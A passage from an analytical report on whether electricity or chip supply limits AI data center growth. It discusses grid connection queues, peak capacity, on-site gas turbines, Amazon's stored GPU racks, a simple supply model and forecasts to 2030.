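| Transformers | 2–3 years on average, some longer | Full order books |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | About 3 years in late 2023 | Full order books |
| The data center itself | 1–2 years | – |

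The figure for studies covers agreements that power plants signed in 2023. Data centers go through a separate but similar process, so the figure is only a rough guide to their waits. The total wait is shorter than the sum of the rows because the steps overlap. For example, a utility can order transformers before the studies end. Even so, CSIS reported waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market.

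Finally, the utility tests the equipment and switches on the supply, often in stages as the operator fills the building with servers. Many sites never use all the power they reserved. The IEA cites a study by the Electric Power Research Institute in which hyperscalers' data centers used an average of 75 percent of their connected capacity over a year, and smaller shared sites used 57 percent. So some of the grid capacity that new projects are waiting for is reserved but unused.

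### Energy, peak capacity and connections

People who say the US is short of electricity can mean any of three problems, each with a different remedy: the country generates too little over a year, it has too few power plants for the busiest hours, or new customers cannot connect to the grid.

The US has enough generating capacity to meet its electricity use over a year. Data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the total, which puts total US use at about 4,000 terawatt-hours. That averages about 460 gigawatts, while US power plants could in theory produce 1,318 gigawatts at once. IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts that US use will grow by close to 2 percent this year. That is fast by recent standards but manageable, since US use grew by 5 percent or more in some years between the 1950s and the 1970s.

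Peak capacity is tighter. A grid has to meet demand on the hottest afternoon and the coldest morning, when solar or wind output may be low. PJM, the largest US grid operator, therefore counts only part of each plant's maximum output toward meeting peak demand. CSIS lists the shares as 95 percent for nuclear, 84 for coal, 78 for gas, 34 for onshore wind and 13 for solar. To cover a 1-gigawatt data center at the peak, PJM would need about 1.3 gigawatts of gas plants or 7.7 gigawatts of solar farms.

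From 2010 to early 2025, US power companies added 172 gigawatts of nominal capacity. But much of it was wind and solar power that replaced coal, so by CSIS's rough calculation the capacity available at peak demand stayed flat or fell. Auction prices support that account. PJM pays power plants to be available at peak times, and the cost of its auction rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year. In 2025 it could not buy as much future capacity as it expected to need.

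Even where there are enough power plants, a new data center can also lack a connection because the line to the site is full or the studies are unfinished. Works in Progress considers this the real bottleneck and argues that the US has enough electricity but cannot get it to the data centers, but CSIS writes that there is effectively no spare capacity nationally. These views conflict less than they seem to, because new power plants also wait in queues to be connected. Works in Progress reports that the auction would have cost 63 percent less if 30 percent of the renewable projects stuck in PJM's queue had been connected.

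### Room for data centers that cut their use at the peak

Much of the grid's capacity is idle for most of the year. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, estimated how much new demand the US grid could serve if new customers used less electricity during the busiest hours.

They took nine years of hourly demand, from 2016 to 2024, for 22 regional grids that together serve 95 percent of US peak demand. For each grid, they treated the highest demand recorded in summer and in winter as the most it could supply in that season. They then added a constant new load and worked out how far it would have to fall in each hour to keep the total below the limit. The share of its energy that the new load gives up in a year is

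r = Σ max(0, D + L − P) / (8,760 × L)

where D is existing demand in each hour, L is the new load, P is the seasonal limit, and the sum runs over the 8,760 hours of the year. If the limit is 100 gigawatts and the new load is 10, the new load can run in full when everyone else uses 85 gigawatts. When they use 94, it has to give up 4. The researchers raised L until the average of r over the nine years reached a chosen level, then added up the results for the 22 grids:

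| Energy the new load gives up | Room for new load | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

For comparison, Epoch AI put the power capacity of all the world's AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025.

A cut of 0.25 percent would cost an operator little, since it amounts to 22 hours of full use a year, or about $200 in rent per B200 at November's price. Opening one month earlier would gain as many hours as 33 years of such cuts would lose. The site usually wouldn't have to shut down either, because the equivalent of 22 full hours would be spread over 85 hours, making the average cut about a quarter of the new load.

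An operator can cut the power it draws from the grid by running its own generators or batteries, moving work to another region, or postponing work that is not urgent. Google has reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in several US regions, Europe and Taiwan. Training can usually wait a few hours, but chatbot users expect an immediate answer, so companies that mainly run models for users would depend more on batteries and generators.

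The estimate of 76 gigawatts leaves out transmission limits, as the researchers acknowledge. A region's spare power plants can be on one side of a fully loaded transmission line while the data center is on the other, so less capacity is probably available at the sites developers want. The estimate also leaves out how quickly power plants can start and change their output.

The limits are open to question. The study applies the summer limit in April, May, September and October, when power companies often shut plants for maintenance. It also assumes that a grid can still supply as much power as its past record, though coal plants have closed since some of those records were set. The nine-year average also doesn't show how bad the worst years could be, when a winter storm might require cuts for days.

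Other assumptions make the estimate too cautious. The researchers did not count the reserves that grid operators keep above past peaks, and they assumed that data centers draw their full load around the clock, which real ones do not. On balance, 76 gigawatts is better read as a sign of ample room for new demand than as an amount utilities could contract to supply. The researchers write that the US will still need new power plants and lines.

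The room for new demand is also unevenly spread. At 0.25 percent, PJM has room for about 13 gigawatts and the main Texas grid has room for 6.5 gigawatts. The Texas figure is less than 3 percent of what large customers there had requested by January 2026.

### US rules on connecting large customers

Regulators have begun to offer faster connections to customers who accept cuts to their power. According to Duke's Nicholas Institute, US energy secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in October 2025 to consider a fast track for large customers that either agree to cut their use or locate beside a power plant whose output operators can control. FERC regulates the interstate grid, but states have traditionally overseen how utilities connect their customers, so such a rule would shift some authority from the states to the federal government. In December 2025,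 FERC separately ordered PJM to write clearer terms for data centers beside power plants.

Texas passed a law in 2025, before there was a federal rule, that requires new sites of 75 megawatts or more to be able to reduce their electricity use in a grid emergency. The law, Senate Bill 6, also requires developers to disclose similar requests for power they have made elsewhere in the state, which should make duplicates easier to find. In California, the utility PG&E connects some customers sooner if they agree to use less power when the local grid is full.

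IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stalled in connection queues worldwide. It estimates that flexible connections and better use of existing lines could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts. The stalled projects include power plants and storage as well as data centers, and many are speculative.

### Gas power on site

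A developer can generate its own power instead of waiting, and nearly all who plan to do so in the US have chosen natural gas. The main difficulty is reliability, because a single gas turbine is available only 85 to 95 percent of the time, while data centers aim to have power at least 99.999 percent of the time, or all but about five minutes a year.

Ten 100-megawatt turbines could supply a 1-gigawatt data center, but if each is available 95 percent of the time, all ten work at once only 60 percent of the time. With 14 turbines, the site would fall short of full power for almost four hours a year. Cutting that to about three minutes would take 16 turbines. This is consistent with the IEA's finding that a site without a grid connection needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses. The calculation assumes that turbines fail independently, but a break in the gas pipeline would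 stop them all, so some sites also store liquid fuel.

AI also causes unusually sudden swings in demand, because thousands of chips start and stop the same task together. One training site's demand rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. A typical small turbine needs about five minutes to start up and reach full output, so batteries have to supply the power until then.

The spare turbines make on-site power expensive. The IEA estimates that it costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour at 85 percent availability, compared with as little as $60 for large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana. For an accelerator that uses 2 kilowatts, that is about $0.40 an hour instead of $0.12, which an operator renting out B200s could afford fairly easily. In Europe, where gas costs more, on-site power would cost $190 to $300 per megawatt-hour, and few developers there plan to use it.

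Even developers that can afford turbines cannot get them quickly. US buyers ordered about 54 gigawatts of turbines in 2025, a little over 40 percent of world orders, which implies a world total of around 130 gigawatts. The leading manufacturers can make only 50 to 60 gigawatts a year. Waits have reached five years or more, partly because buyers rush to reserve turbines before the queue gets longer. A developer that ordered large turbines in late 2026 might not get them until 2031 or later, by which time some grid connections requested at the same time would already be available.

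Data centers are a small part of turbine demand. The IEA could trace only about 10 percent of US orders directly to them, though utilities ordered other turbines partly to supply data centers through the grid. Developers who can't tolerate much delay can offer more for an early place in the queue. At the IEA's cost of $2,000 per kilowatt, sixteen 100-megawatt turbines would cost $3.2 billion, while the 400,000 to 500,000 accelerators they could power would cost around $30 billion at B300 system prices.

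Smaller machines, such as large piston engines and turbines derived from aircraft engines, are often quicker to install. A site that uses many small units also needs fewer spares, because each failure removes less of its power. Fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, are quieter and pollute the air less. They are useful where local rules would block an engine, but usually cost more than turbines of the same capacity.

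Developers have announced far more on-site power for data centers than they have started building. By early 2026 they had proposed more than 75 gigawatts in the US. The IEA used satellite images to track 63 of these plants, totaling 50 gigawatts. In February 2026, three quarters of that capacity showed no sign of construction and about 5 percent was complete. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site power worldwide by 2030, enough to supply 9 to 20 gigawatts of data centers after allowing for spare generators. In the US, that would cover 6 to 13 percent of the growth in data center capacity, so most new sites will still depend on the grid.

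### Solar with batteries, and nuclear

Solar panels and batteries avoid the turbine queue, and US developers installed a record 30 gigawatts of solar in 2024. Running a data center on them alone takes a very large site. If the panels produce the equivalent of six hours of full output a day, a 1-gigawatt data center needs at least 4 gigawatts of panels and roughly 15 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the night. It needs more of both for cloudy weeks.

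Most companies therefore combine solar with gas or the grid. Meta planned 1.5 gigawatts of solar for its 2-gigawatt data center in Louisiana, alongside new gas plants. Batteries are also useful without solar, since they let a data center accept cuts to its grid power when demand peaks. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centers will have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030, up from about 5 in 2025.

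Existing nuclear plants have grid connections and run around the clock, but they have little spare output to sell. By early 2025, owners had planned or considered restarting three closed US reactors with a combined capacity of about 2.2 gigawatts, including the one at Three Mile Island whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. CSIS reports that owners have dismantled too much of the other closed reactors to restart them. Upgrades to working reactors could add around 3 gigawatts.

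A data center that buys power from an existing plant may open sooner, but other customers then need to replace that power. Agreements to buy power from future small nuclear reactors grew from 25 to 45 gigawatts during 2025, but the IEA does not expect the first of these reactors to operate until around 2030.

### How much electricity data centers will use

In April 2026 the IEA projected that the world's data centers would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. That would be about 3 percent of world electricity use. AI-focused sites would account for 465 of the 950 terawatt-hours, an average draw of 53 gigawatts.

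The International Energy Agency's November outlook projects that data centers' total electricity use will roughly double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) puts the figure at 1,000 terawatt-hours under governments' stated policies, with AI sites responsible for about three quarters of the increase.

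Other forecasts are much higher. In 2025 Anthropic expected AI in the US alone to need at least 50 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. Works in Progress cites a projection of 100 gigawatts for AI worldwide in 2030 if growth continues at its 2025 rate. Part of the difference comes from comparing maximum capacity with average use. At 75 percent utilisation, the IEA's average of 53 gigawatts would require about 70 gigawatts of capacity.

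The IEA also accounts for these bottlenecks in its projection. It starts from the number of servers the industry expects to ship, and it kept its 2030 figure close to the one it published a year earlier, despite much higher investment, because equipment and grid connections were in short supply. The projection therefore estimates how much electricity data centers will be able to use, and companies would probably use more if they could connect sooner.

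World totals also don't show local shortages. A country can have ample power overall but no spare grid capacity in the few areas where developers want to build. 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026) reports that the November outlook compares the power demand of fewer than 100 planned data centers to the UK's peak demand. According to Asianet Newsable, planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grid can now support.

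### Local opposition

A project with a place in the queue still needs permission to build, and residents increasingly object over electricity bills, water, noise and air pollution. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion, according to a count by Data Center Watch that the IEA cites. That total includes projects that may only be delayed, so it overstates the lost investment.

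Opposition had spread by 3 November 2026, when voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers. Citing CNBC's count, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) that voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Places that hold such votes are likely to have strong opposition already, so the results are a poor measure of opinion elsewhere.

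Data centers can raise other customers' electricity bills, because regulators may make those customers pay part of the cost of lines and power plants that utilities build for data centers. If a data center opens late or uses less power than it reserved, customers may pay for equipment that nobody needs yet. But where the grid has spare capacity, a large, steady customer can also lower bills by sharing the fixed costs. The IEA recommends tariffs that charge data centers for the upgrades they cause. Operators could accept these fairly easily, since they spend little of their revenue on power.

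On-site generation can increase local opposition because neighbours are exposed to the turbines' noise and exhaust. A developer that loses a local vote can look for another site, but it will usually have to file a new connection request there and wait for new studies.

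## Whether chips or electricity set the limit

In late 2026 analysts disagreed about whether chips or electricity limited the growth of compute. Some cited chips sitting in warehouses for lack of power, while others cited chipmakers whose output was sold out years ahead.

### Amazon's stored racks

Internal Amazon emails that Business Insider described in October 2026 are the most striking evidence of a power limit. Some of Amazon's US data centers had room for more racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips but not enough power to turn them on, so the company kept the racks in warehouses. According to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of racks in August and about $3 billion worth each month after that. Sunil (2026) reported in *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* that one team lacked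 "a clear forecasted path" for getting the racks into data centers.

These sums are large, but they buy a small share of the world's chips. At about $68,000 per GPU, $3 billion buys 44,000 GPUs, or 3 percent of the accelerators JPMorgan forecasts the industry will ship in an average month of 2026. All the racks expected from August to October would need around 340 megawatts. Amazon already operates 13.9 gigawatts of data centers and has another 44 gigawatts in development, according to Cleanview Research figures cited by Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. The emails list expected deliveries but don't show how many racks stayed in storage or for how long.

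Amazon may have bought racks early on purpose. It used to take ownership of them when they reached the data center. According to SecurityDog (2026), *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?*, Amazon now takes and pays for them sooner, under a process called Early Rack Receipt, because suppliers might otherwise sell the scarce hardware to someone else. An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice" and denied that the company lacked a plan for installing them.

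Buying GPUs early makes financial sense. A $68,000 GPU with a four-year working life loses about $1,400 of value each month it sits in storage. An empty powered slot forgoes about $4,400 a month in rent, even at a conservative $6 an hour. Storing a GPU for three months therefore costs about as much as leaving a slot empty for one. Amazon can also lose reserved grid capacity if a project misses its milestones, which is another reason to have racks ready.

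Some racks would be stored even if chips and power were in balance over the year, because racks arrive steadily while a new substation may add 300 megawatts in one day. So Amazon's stored racks show a shortage of power at particular sites, but also that Amazon expected chips to stay scarce, because it would have had little reason to pay early for something it could easily buy later.

An internal Amazon document from 2024 already described "headwinds in power", along with problems over permits, water and labor, according to Fortune's *Amazon’s datacenter buildout is pushing limits* (2024). In 2023 Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs Amazon's AI infrastructure, told the company's chief executive that its cloud business would no longer be short of capacity by 2027. He now expects demand to still exceed supply that year.

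### Too few sites for the chips

Morgan Stanley expects the problem to spread across the US. It forecasts that through 2028, data center developers will have about a third less electricity than they would need to run the chips the bank expects to be sold (Bryant, 2026, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*). Its analysts wrote that there are "more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them".

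The forecast depends on chip sales as much as on power. If a lack of memory or wafers keeps sales below what Morgan Stanley expects, the power shortfall shrinks. Buyers can also install chips in other countries. If the US takes half of the world's accelerators and lacks power for a third of them, buyers would have to redirect a sixth of world supply, which is a lot but not impossible.

Construction is running late too. Half of the large data center projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground by October, according to the market intelligence firm Currence. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, cites a Bloomberg finding that only a third of the 12 gigawatts of US campuses planned for the year were under construction. NYU DRI reports that nearly half face delay or cancellation, and that the utility AEP Ohio has stopped connecting new data centers. These shares are weak evidence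 because developers announce more projects than they expect to build. AEP Ohio's pause is better evidence because it affects every project in its area, including those that developers seriously intend to build.

Some of these delays have causes other than electricity. Mills (2026) reports in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* that Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects cancelled or significantly delayed since January, and linked 76 of them to local opposition. More turbines and transformers would not have prevented most of these cancellations and delays, although higher electricity bills are one reason residents object.

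Nvidia's actions suggest that it takes the shortage of data center sites and power seriously. It is guaranteeing $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments to help the developer SB Energy build data centers, and its latest results list shortages of land, power, buildings and capital as risks to its business, Wallstreetcn reports. Nvidia would have less reason to guarantee those payments if its customers already had enough sites.

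### Sold-out chips and affordable power

Suppliers' reports of shortages support the view that chips are the limit. TSMC told customers in December that it had no more wafers to offer, and SK Hynix said its memory was effectively sold out through 2029. But buyers may have ordered those chips for data centers that will open late, so some chips could still lack power.

Designers' use of scarce memory is more informative. Some moved from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks to build more accelerators from the same supply, which makes little sense for a company that expects to leave the extra chips in a warehouse.

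Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck in the US than most people think. *The real bottleneck*, by fullmetalresearcher, restates Epoch's central point that companies spending enormous sums on chips will pay a premium for reliable electricity. That fits the earlier calculation that paying triple for power for a year is worthwhile if it gets a data center running a few months sooner.

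Epoch AI's later work mostly supports this view. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record power capacity of a single AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Record computing capacity has doubled every seven months, according to its *AI data centers*. The largest site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 1,475,000 in November 2026.

The record for the largest site reflects only what the best-connected developer has built. But the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which is about the same rate as the largest site. There is therefore no sign yet that power has held back ordinary projects much more than the leading one. This pace may be harder to keep up. In April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 gigawatts in operation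 out of more than 9 planned by 2029.

Horton disputes that a higher price solves the problem. She argues that solar panels and batteries are quick to make, but a gigawatt site still needs custom high-voltage transformers, which have recently taken five years or more to arrive. Transformer makers are also wary of expanding. US power companies added more than 200 gigawatts of plants between 2000 and 2005, then demand fell sharply, and the manufacturer ABB closed factories and cut a tenth of its transformer staff.

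Her argument is strong for the total supply of transformers, which cannot rise quickly at any price. It is weaker for AI companies because they can outbid other buyers, as they have for wafers. Five years is also well above the IEA's average of two to three years. The largest sites still got built, often using rented gas turbines for power.

### How both can be true

Suppose one company has chips for 100 racks and power for 60, while another has chips for 60 and power for 100. Together they have enough chips and power for 160 racks, but they can run only 120 because the first is short of power and the second is short of chips. National totals would show no shortage of either. The companies could run all 160 if they traded freely, but contracts, cooling systems and customers' locations often prevent such trades.

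Whether chips or electricity set the limit also varied during 2026. Early in the year, neoclouds waited months for Blackwell clusters. By October, Amazon had more racks than it could power at some sites. Neither episode is good evidence of average conditions over the year.

Rising rents fit both explanations, because a shortage of either chips or power raises them. The prices of chips without power and of powered space without chips would better distinguish the two. If power were the only limit, buyers would stop rushing to get chips and some would sell their surplus cheaply, whereas if chips were the only limit, powered buildings would stand empty and their owners would cut the rent. Neither had happened by October. Bryant writes that Amazon was paying early to secure racks, while suppliers of on-site power had growing backlogs and top electricians earned $750,000 a year. This suggests that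 the supply of chips and the supply of power would each have allowed a similar amount of compute.

### When the limit switches

A simple model shows how close. The number of new accelerators that can run in a year is

N = min(A, (P + F)/e)

where A is the number delivered, P is the new powered capacity, F is the power freed by removing old chips, and e is the power each new accelerator needs, including cooling and networking.

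JPMorgan forecast 16.3 million accelerators for 2026. If the US takes half, A is 8.15 million. The model again sets e at 2 kilowatts, which is between the 2.5 kilowatts a B200 needs and the 1.5-kilowatt average implied by Epoch AI's estimate of about 30 gigawatts for all the chips sold by the end of 2025. P is the 12 gigawatts planned for the US in 2026.

| Case | Power the new chips need | Power available | Accelerators that can run | Limit |
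|---|---|---|---|---|
| All planned sites open on time | 16.3 GW | 12 GW | 6.0 million | Power |
| Sites open six months late | 16.3 GW | 8.9 GW | 4.5 million | Power |
| Chip output stays at its 2025 level | 10.1 GW | 12 GW | 5.05 million | Chips |
| Each accelerator needs 1.4 kW | 11.4 GW | 12 GW | 8.15 million | Chips |
| Owners remove old chips that use 4.5 GW | 16.3 GW | 16.5 GW | 8.15 million | Chips |

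With 12 gigawatts available, electricity replaces chips as the limit when the US receives 6 million accelerators, which corresponds to 12 million worldwide. The worldwide figure is between the 10.1 million shipped in 2025 and the 16.3 million forecast for 2026.

A delay reduces the capacity that opens in a given year by more when construction is growing quickly. The second row assumes that developers plan to add 80 percent more capacity each year than the year before. If every site opens six months late, the sites that open in 2026 are those planned for July 2025 through June 2026, and they have about 25 percent less capacity than developers had planned for 2026. With a one-year delay, the shortfall would be 44 percent.

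The model probably overstates how scarce US power was. If only 6 million of the 8.15 million accelerators could run, more than 2 million, worth about $146 billion, would have sat idle or gone abroad. Nothing reported about Amazon comes near that. Wallstreetcn puts AI companies' assets not yet in service at nearly $350 billion, but such a figure would normally include unfinished buildings. The count of 12 gigawatts probably leaves out smaller sites and spare room in existing ones, and chips that ship late in the year are not due to run until the next. However, some of the 12 gigawatts is for ordinary computing and the US may take more than half of the chips, both of which would make power scarcer than the model suggests.

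For later years, growth rates matter more than the starting point. The computing power of chips sold has grown 2.5-fold a year, while hardware has become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. The power that new chips need therefore grows by

2.5/1.4 ≈ 1.8-fold a year

If chips and power are in balance in 2026, each year's new powered capacity is 50 percent larger than the last, and efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, new power in 2028 will be enough for only 71 percent of that year's new chips. That 29 percent shortfall is close to Morgan Stanley's figure of a third. If efficiency improves by 60 percent a year instead, there will be enough power for 92 percent of the new chips. If efficiency improves by 40 percent but the computing power of new chips only doubles each year, there will be enough power for all of them, and chips will be the limit.

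Measuring compute by raw arithmetic may understate how much AI work the available electricity can support. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Users therefore got about 1.8 times as much work from each unit of arithmetic, which eases the limits set by both chips and electricity.

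### Replacing old chips at powered sites

Bryant notes that the research firm BloombergNEF has suggested that owners who cannot get more power could replace old accelerators with newer ones. A 100-megawatt site can run about 57,000 H100s. The same power can run 40,000 B200s, which do the work of about 91,000 H100s on 8-bit numbers, a gain of 59 percent. Replacing A100s, which draw 400 watts each, with B200s would nearly triple the site's computing power.

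At late November rents, replacing H100s with B200s looked profitable. An H100 earned about $1.69 an hour for each kilowatt it used, while a B200 earned $3.63, or about $2.85 after the cost of the new system. Yet earlier in the year customers were renewing H100 leases for as long as four years, probably because owners could not get enough new chips or could not easily install them.

Many older sites have space and power but cannot take dense, liquid-cooled racks without costly changes, according to *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026). New racks can draw 120 to 250 kilowatts each and may need stronger floors. The power and cooling equipment takes 18 to 24 months to arrive. These figures come from an executive at SambaNova, which sells air-cooled racks for such sites, so he has an interest in stressing the difficulty.

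Replacing old chips can also free only a limited amount of power. The 4.5 gigawatts in the table is probably more than half the power used by US accelerators sold before 2025. Replacing a working chip adds compute only if the new chip would otherwise have had no power. When chips are the limit, it is better to put the new chip in a new site and keep the old one running.

### The US, China and the Gulf

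China is short of chips rather than electricity, the reverse of the US. Chinese designers will together make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, these would need around 2.3 gigawatts, and the country has more than 24 gigawatts of data centers. Fortune (2025) reported that Rui Ma, the founder of Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people there regarded energy for AI as a "solved problem".

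Ma, in *AI’s Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, also cites an estimate by the investment bank Macquarie that AI in China will need power through 2030 equal to 1 to 5 percent of what the country added over the previous five years. For the US, the figure is 50 to 70 percent. China's figure is low partly because it lacks chips. If it could import several million accelerators a year, it would need much more power for AI, though it would still have far more room to supply it than the US.

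The Gulf states have cheap energy and quick approvals, but they depend on US licenses for chips and have had a war nearby. Epoch AI lists a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Neom in Saudi Arabia, whose first 300 megawatts should open in 2028. Those 300 megawatts are enough for about 150,000 accelerators, or 1 percent of the world's 2026 output. The campus agreement is worth $5 billion, while filling the campus with 750,000 accelerators at B300 prices would cost about $51 billion. The plan dates from before the war with Iran. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail compute growth but could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

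Sending chips to places with available power would ease both shortages, but government policy limits this. China has the most available power, but US rules restrict exports of the best chips there and Beijing discourages chip imports. Gulf sites are open to American companies but will be too small to use surplus US chips before 2028.

### Forecasts to 2030

In August 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast that AI data centers in the US would need more than 50 gigawatts by 2030, up from an estimated 5 at the time, according to S&P Global. They forecast more than 100 gigawatts worldwide. The forecasts extended existing trends and assumed that the US would keep half of the world's capacity, according to Epoch AI.

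The forecast's starting point of 5 gigawatts in 2025 now looks low. If half of the 30 gigawatts for chips sold by the end of that year was in the US, the US total was 15 gigawatts. That total isn't directly comparable with the forecast's 5 gigawatts, because it counts every chip sold as if it were running at full power. But even if US capacity was only 10 gigawatts in 2025, it would have to grow fivefold by 2030 to reach the forecast, instead of tenfold.

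In an earlier forecast, from April 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest single system would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts by June 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI thought the chips and money would probably be available but doubted that the power would be. Since then, power at the largest site has grown faster than the annual doubling the forecast assumed. Meanwhile, the industry has run short of memory and wafers, and borrowing has become harder. The forecast may still prove right about 2030, but power was not the first of the three resources to run short across the industry.

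The Institute for Progress (IFP) warned that AI's power needs could grow by more than 130 gigawatts worldwide by 2030 while US generation grew by only 30. The US figure now looks too low. If US electricity use keeps growing by 2 percent a year, the rate the IEA forecasts for 2026, average generation will rise by about 9 gigawatts a year, or 30 gigawatts in a little over three years. But AI would have to share that increase with all other electricity users.

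Goldman Sachs expects data centers' power demand worldwide to rise by 170 percent between 2025 and 2030, with more than 60 percent of the growth in the US. The IEA expects demand only to double, partly because it assumes that bottlenecks will slow construction. Goldman's head of digital infrastructure banking, Jason Tofsky, calls power "probably the forever bottleneck". Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* is more hopeful and, like the Duke study, relies on data centers using less power at peak times. In EPRI's 2026 scenarios, gas is the cheapest power source for the US. The scenario with the highest demand would require companies to build gas plants at more than twice the recent rate. That would be difficult while turbine makers have years of orders to fill.

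The IEA's projection implies about 70 gigawatts of capacity at AI-focused sites in 2030, which looks hard to reconcile with chip output and the industry's plans. Chips sold by the end of 2025 need 30 gigawatts, and those forecast for 2026 would add about 33. Even if annual output then stayed at the 2026 level, the total would pass 100 gigawatts in early 2028, without subtracting retired chips. Some chips will run in ordinary data centers or below full power, but that is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

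The IEA's November outlook identifies 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026). That would power 25 million accelerators at 2 kilowatts each, or about 18 months of output at the 2026 rate. Power is therefore likely to become the main limit in the US by about 2028 if chipmakers meet their expansion plans, but chips could remain the limit for longer if memory stays as scarce as SK Hynix expects.
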